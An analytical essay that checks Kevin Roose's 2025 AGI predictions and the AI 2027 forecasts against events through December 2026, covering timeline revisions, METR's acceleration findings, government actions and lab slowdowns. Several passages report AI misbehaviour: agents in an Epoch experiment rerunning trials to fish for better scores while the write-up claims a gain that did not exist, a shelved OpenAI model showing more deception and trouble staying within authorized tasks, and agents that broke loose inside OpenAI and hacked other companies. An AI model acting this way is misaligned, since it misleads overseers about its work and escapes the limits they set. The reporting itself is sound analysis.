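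Roose called some of the group's views extreme, citing Kokotajlo, who told him in 2024 that there was a 70% chance AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He also noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical movement popular among technology workers that had issued dire warnings about AI for years. A reader could reasonably suspect that people in this circle lean toward short timelines, though neither fact shows that the dates were wrong. In 2021, Lifland's own median date for AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased toward short timelines.

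The column's only outside critic is Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He had read the report and said it did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence", or in how AI was actually developing. Roose replied to such doubts that large technology companies were planning for a world after AGI, and that some crazy-seeming predictions about AI had already come true. He did not quote Farhadi on any particular mistake, but the authors later found some, including a wrongly drawn curve in their graph of coding progress.

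Roose wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence "in the next two to three years". His more important omission was that 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates, by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is only 30%.

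When AI 2027 came out, Alexander published a launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, in which he asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the others' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

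The authors share the blame, since Kokotajlo told Roose that "we predict" AIs better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so", and on the website they called the scenario their best guess. They added a note about the medians to the introduction only in November 2025. Two months later, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they complained that several newspapers had misreported their views, but conceded that they had not displayed their earlier medians very prominently.

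### Later, then sooner

The same post lists the two lead forecasters' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. This definition is stricter than Roose's.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

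Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2028 by February 2025, before Roose interviewed him. He lengthened his timeline again that August, when he largely agreed with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might produce a leap in 2025, but progress on software tasks was somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model.

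AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best AI solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's pace, progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The group expected growth in computing power to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

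The 65% was an average, raised by benchmark scores and data-center construction. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The feedback loop doesn't start without that boost, so in early 2026 the forecast was doing worst on its central claim.

The dates then began to move closer. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that level when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported small changes. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

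On November 10 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast for the superhuman researcher, at least, was again close to the dates on Kokotajlo's whiteboard.

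The first of the four milestones, the superhuman coder, was forecast for early 2027. It is therefore too early to say whether the forecast Roose reported was right.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The biggest single reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

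From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that the speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The five-month figure is approximate because METR's estimate covers overall progress, while the scenario's multiplier covers algorithms alone. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, so a 1.7-fold overall speed-up would need algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain passes that level around the turn of 2027. By this rough conversion, Anthropic in October 2026 was only two or three months ahead of OpenBrain.

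The underlying estimate of the acceleration is also uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, was convinced. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which the company had said it might "imminently" meet. She added that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Her post and the November forecast rely heavily on the same METR report, so neither independently confirms the other.

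### Would superhuman coders learn the rest?

Roose agreed with AI 2027 that powerful AI was coming soon, as he had argued in his March essay, and he thought such forecasts worth making. But he was not convinced that superhuman coders would "automatically pick up the other skills" they needed to bootstrap their way to general intelligence. He was wary of predictions that assumed progress would be "smooth and exponential, with no major bottlenecks or roadblocks along the way".

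*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the best direct test of the doubt about skills. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The researchers asked AI agents to invent a new way of training language models, then compared the results with a technique, taken from a recent human paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose two models that had never seen the paper, cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The agents had to do everything, from thinking of an idea to running the experiments and deciding when to give up.

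OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a technique that did not improve performance, although its write-up claimed a gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still fell short of it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

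A second experiment had a similar result. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering on their own but made almost no progress on the questions. The papers' original authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reasons for the low scores included poor judgment about what was worth publishing and a failure to abandon bad approaches, which is close to what AI 2027 calls a lack of research taste.

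These results support Roose for 2026. The models had become very good at engineering without becoming good researchers. The results come from only three research problems, though, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. AI 2027 also does not assume that the other skills would come automatically. In its story, research taste is hard to train, and OpenBrain has to work on it deliberately after coding is solved. To dispute that story, Roose needed to doubt that this training would work within a few months, which neither experiment tested.

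The speed-up at Anthropic shows that work can go faster when human researchers supply the judgment and AI does the engineering, so his reservation is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In AI 2027, OpenBrain works this way for the first half of 2027. A faster laboratory may then find a way to train the missing skills, but METR's estimate doesn't show that it will, because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

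The disagreement matters most for the earliest of the new dates. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their main model to a 1.7-fold speed-up, it gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. In the typical run that matched this speed-up, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The agents in the two experiments did not perform at that level, though Anthropic may have had better models that outsiders could not test. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore any further boost from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

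### Was progress smooth?

Roose was right to be wary about smooth progress, but the surprises came in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, but by November 2026 he and his colleagues thought a superhuman researcher was likely within about 14 months. Anyone who had extended the trend in the group's forecasts from January would have been badly wrong.

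These revisions record changes in the forecasters' beliefs, not the speed of AI progress. Greenblatt measured that speed with METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but it doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and about every 135 in 2025. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so by this measure progress was faster than exponential in the same months that Kokotajlo was lengthening his timeline, though he and Greenblatt had expected it to be faster still.

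Some of the swing in 2026 may also reflect better information. The February grading relied on outside estimates of how much AI was helping researchers, while METR had seen internal data by November. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR report from that month, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

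AI 2027 includes bottlenecks, which is why its huge workforce of AI coders only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. Roose could still argue that it underestimates them. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe. Their update calls for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

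## The essay's predictions checked against events to December 2026

Five of the claims below come from the list of beliefs that opens the 2025 essay, and two appear later in it.

| Claim in the 2025 essay | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company will claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 | Met on a loose reading; the period runs to the end of 2027 |
| AI has started to surpass humans in math, coding and medical diagnosis | Held up, though it was premature for math |
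| Hardened skeptics are wrong | Held up against those who deny progress; undecided for those who doubt the dates |
| No level of government has a realistic plan | Mostly held up |
| Leading AI companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily | Partly: two of them delayed models, with little effect on the pace |
| Powerful AI will generate trillions of dollars over a decade | Not yet due |
| Most people won't notice powerful AI until it harms them | Mostly failed so far |

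### Claims to have built AGI

Roose predicted only that a company would claim to have created AGI. Almost any company could make that claim, so the prediction was a weak one. In December 2025 Integral AI, a small startup in Tokyo, announced what it called the first "AGI-capable" model. If that counts, the prediction came true within nine months of the essay.

Most readers would have expected the claim to come from a leading company, and the heads of two such companies came close in early 2026. Altman told Forbes in February that OpenAI had basically built AGI or was very close to it, but later said he had not meant this literally. In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he thought AGI had arrived. Fridman had asked about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. A program might do that with one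 lucrative app and still fail at most of what an office worker does, so Huang's answer is weak evidence of AGI in Roose's sense. Neither man's remark was a formal declaration. An announcement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind would be a much clearer test, and Roose's prediction runs to the end of 2027.

He also expected that arguments over "real" AGI would mostly not matter. They did matter to OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract had let OpenAI's board change the companies' relationship by declaring AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. Roose was closer to the truth outside contracts, because a system's ability to prove a theorem or diagnose a disease doesn't depend on whether people call it AGI.

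### Math, coding and diagnosis

Roose was early on math. When his essay appeared in March 2025, AI could beat most people at contest problems but could not match research mathematicians. Four months later, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. By the end of 2026, AI was solving problems that research mathematicians could not.

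AI also improved quickly at coding. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents learned to automate hours-long software tasks during 2025. They also write that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model had hacking ability, which they compare to a nation state's. All three campaign against superintelligence and have a reason to stress how capable AI has become, but their account of software agrees with what engineers had told Roose a year earlier.

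Medical diagnosis is the field where Roose had the best evidence when he wrote. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Microsoft researchers later reported a bigger gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025). Their system asked questions and ordered tests in 304 hard cases from a medical journal, and reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5% of them, against an average of 20% for 21 doctors. But the doctors could not look anything up or consult a colleague, as they would in a hospital, so the comparison exaggerates the system's lead.

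A model that diagnoses well on paper also may not do so with patients. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested about 1,300 members of the public on made-up medical scenarios. The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full description. People who described the problem to a model themselves identified one in roughly a third of cases, no better than a control group without a model. Roose's claim is right about the reasoning but too generous if taken to cover a doctor's whole job.

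The same gap appears in office work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it hard for them to correct themselves. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

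Epoch sets a demanding standard and does unusual work, so other employers might be easier to satisfy. The result also does not contradict what Roose wrote about particular fields. But it is strong evidence against 2026, the date he gave in passing for AGI itself, because Epoch published it with six weeks of the year left.

### The skeptics

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make it unreasonable to deny that AI has progressed, which the hardened skeptics in Roose's essay did. It is still reasonable to doubt that AGI is close.

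In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Both dates are two decades later than the ones Roose had in mind. The milestone is harder than his, because slow progress in a single occupation is enough to delay it, and the panel answered in April and May, before the most striking results of the year. The panelists were not denying that AI had improved, and some may have moved to earlier dates since.

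Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, accepts the progress but doubts the dates. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet for 2027 he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both agreed that the situation was serious enough to need a real plan under either forecast. This supports Roose's advice to prepare, and shows that a person can reject his dates without lulling people into a false sense of security.

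Other critics object to the warnings. Cal Newport, a computer science professor, called the catastrophic predictions of AI executives misleading in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Brian Merchant, who had called such talk marketing in 2023, still rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity. He argues in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that what technology companies are already doing is bad enough. Better test scores do not refute either critic, since a system can be very capable without being about to kill everyone.

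By October 2026 Roose was describing skeptics more fairly. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), he and Newton named Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender as people who think language models have flaws that will keep them from reaching anything like superintelligence. Their claim is about the limits of one technology, and nothing that happened in 2026 has disproved it.

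### A plan for government

Roose's statement that no level of government had a realistic plan was too sweeping even in March 2025. The European Union had adopted its AI Act the year before, and from August 2025 the law required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the Act mainly regulates products and contains no plan for mass unemployment or for AI that improves itself, and the largest American laboratories are outside Europe.

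The US government gained influence over AI companies in 2026 without explaining how it would use that influence. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

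These events show that Washington could act quickly, which Roose had not denied, but they support his view that it was unprepared. A government with a plan would normally tell companies in advance what they had to do to keep a model on the market. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. The administration may have a more coherent policy than outsiders can see, but a secret policy does little to help the schools, employers and local officials whom Roose also thought unprepared.

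### Slowing down

Roose thought leading companies were unlikely to "pump the brakes voluntarily" because so much money was going into new models. He seemed right for a year and a half. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", in a post that Osterhout (2026) reproduces in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*. The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned how Coxon could be so sure after six weeks on the job, though Coxon said he had spent three years doing such research at the two companies.

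Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the aims its makers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. On November 30 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

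No law required either decision, so Roose's prediction failed if any voluntary delay counts as braking. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's training delay, during which smaller-scale research continues. It found that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. The forecasters want a much longer pause, but even if their estimate is five times too low, the delay would postpone those capabilities by about two weeks. The companies have shown that they will hold back a particular model, which Roose did not expect, but they have not yet slowed the race much.

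### Trillions of dollars

The essay's economic prediction runs to March 2035, and the evidence so far is mixed. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the government's upward revision partly to business investment in AI. But building a data center adds to measured growth even if its computers never do anything useful. Output per hour worked is a better sign of whether they do. It rose 2.1% over the past year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

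Slow productivity growth is only weak evidence against Roose's prediction that AI will generate "trillions" of dollars, because a small gain would be enough to fulfil it. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, or about $300 trillion over a decade at that level. If AI added 1% to that, it would generate $3 trillion. A gain that small could easily be hidden by the normal variation in productivity figures, at least for the first few years.

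He also predicted that AI would tilt military power toward the nations that control it, and the Pentagon has acted as if it agrees. According to a review of Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* (Kirkus Reviews, 2026), AI executives wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the technology for "all lawful purposes". This shows that the military values AI, but not that AI has changed the balance of power between countries.

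### Who noticed, and when

Roose feared that most people would not realize powerful AI was here until it was "staring them in the face", by taking their job, drawing them into a scam or hurting someone they loved. He presented this as a risk, not a firm forecast. If it had come true, only people AI had already hurt would have cared about it in 2026.

The public was concerned about AI. Most American adults thought it was developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* describes opposition to data centers as a key issue in the midterm elections, and job losses and even extinction as constant topics of conversation. Merchant wrote in September that people who rarely talk about AI had been asking him whether it was going to kill everyone. They were reacting to a warning, Coxon's resignation post,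 rather than to an injury.

The public was also fairly well informed about existing AI, which Roose had worried people would fail to notice. Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults in August for *The AI expectations gap* (2026), and the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. They differed about the future. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Employees of an AI company may be too optimistic about its product, so the gap does not prove that the public underestimates AI.

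Some harms did become visible late. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not give a public account until the end of July, and even then it understated the incidents. OpenAI was responsible for the delay, since the public could not have noticed the incidents on its own, however much attention it paid.

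In a November report covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report points to AI as a possible cause, though higher interest rates or a correction after heavy pandemic hiring could also explain some of the gap. According to the report, the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Roose imagined AI visibly eliminating a person's job, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether AI was involved, so this kind of harm could spread for years without becoming obvious.

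### What Roose says now

*The AGI Chronicles*, published on October 6, 2026, ends with more worry than the essay, in which Roose had said it might be too early to tell whether AGI would be great or terrible. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he writes that he fears the harms AI systems may cause and that "we are running out of time to align them with our values". He was harsher in an interview that month, saying "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths", which became the headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026). He also points out, according to NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), that the executives behind AI have been fighting for a decade or more over whether it could escape human control.

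On his podcast, Roose is more hopeful. Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, call their approach "AI realism" and argue that the news media could use more of it. They believe "nothing is inevitable", and they expect neither a preordained dystopia nor the utopia that some enthusiasts promise after AGI. They say they take warnings from lab employees seriously but have "always resisted being doomer journalists", because coverage that leaves room only for panic can make readers feel hopeless. This is consistent with the 2025 essay, in which Roose was confident that powerful AI was coming but unsure what it would do.

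Roose has not disowned the essay's main point, and his website still features a piece, apparently this one, on why "we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously". His remark about running out of time has no date or probability attached, so we can't tell from it whether he has changed his forecast of AGI in 2026 or raised the 5% to 10% p(doom) he gave in September 2025. If AGI arrives on schedule but the work of making it safe falls behind, he could become more worried without changing either number.
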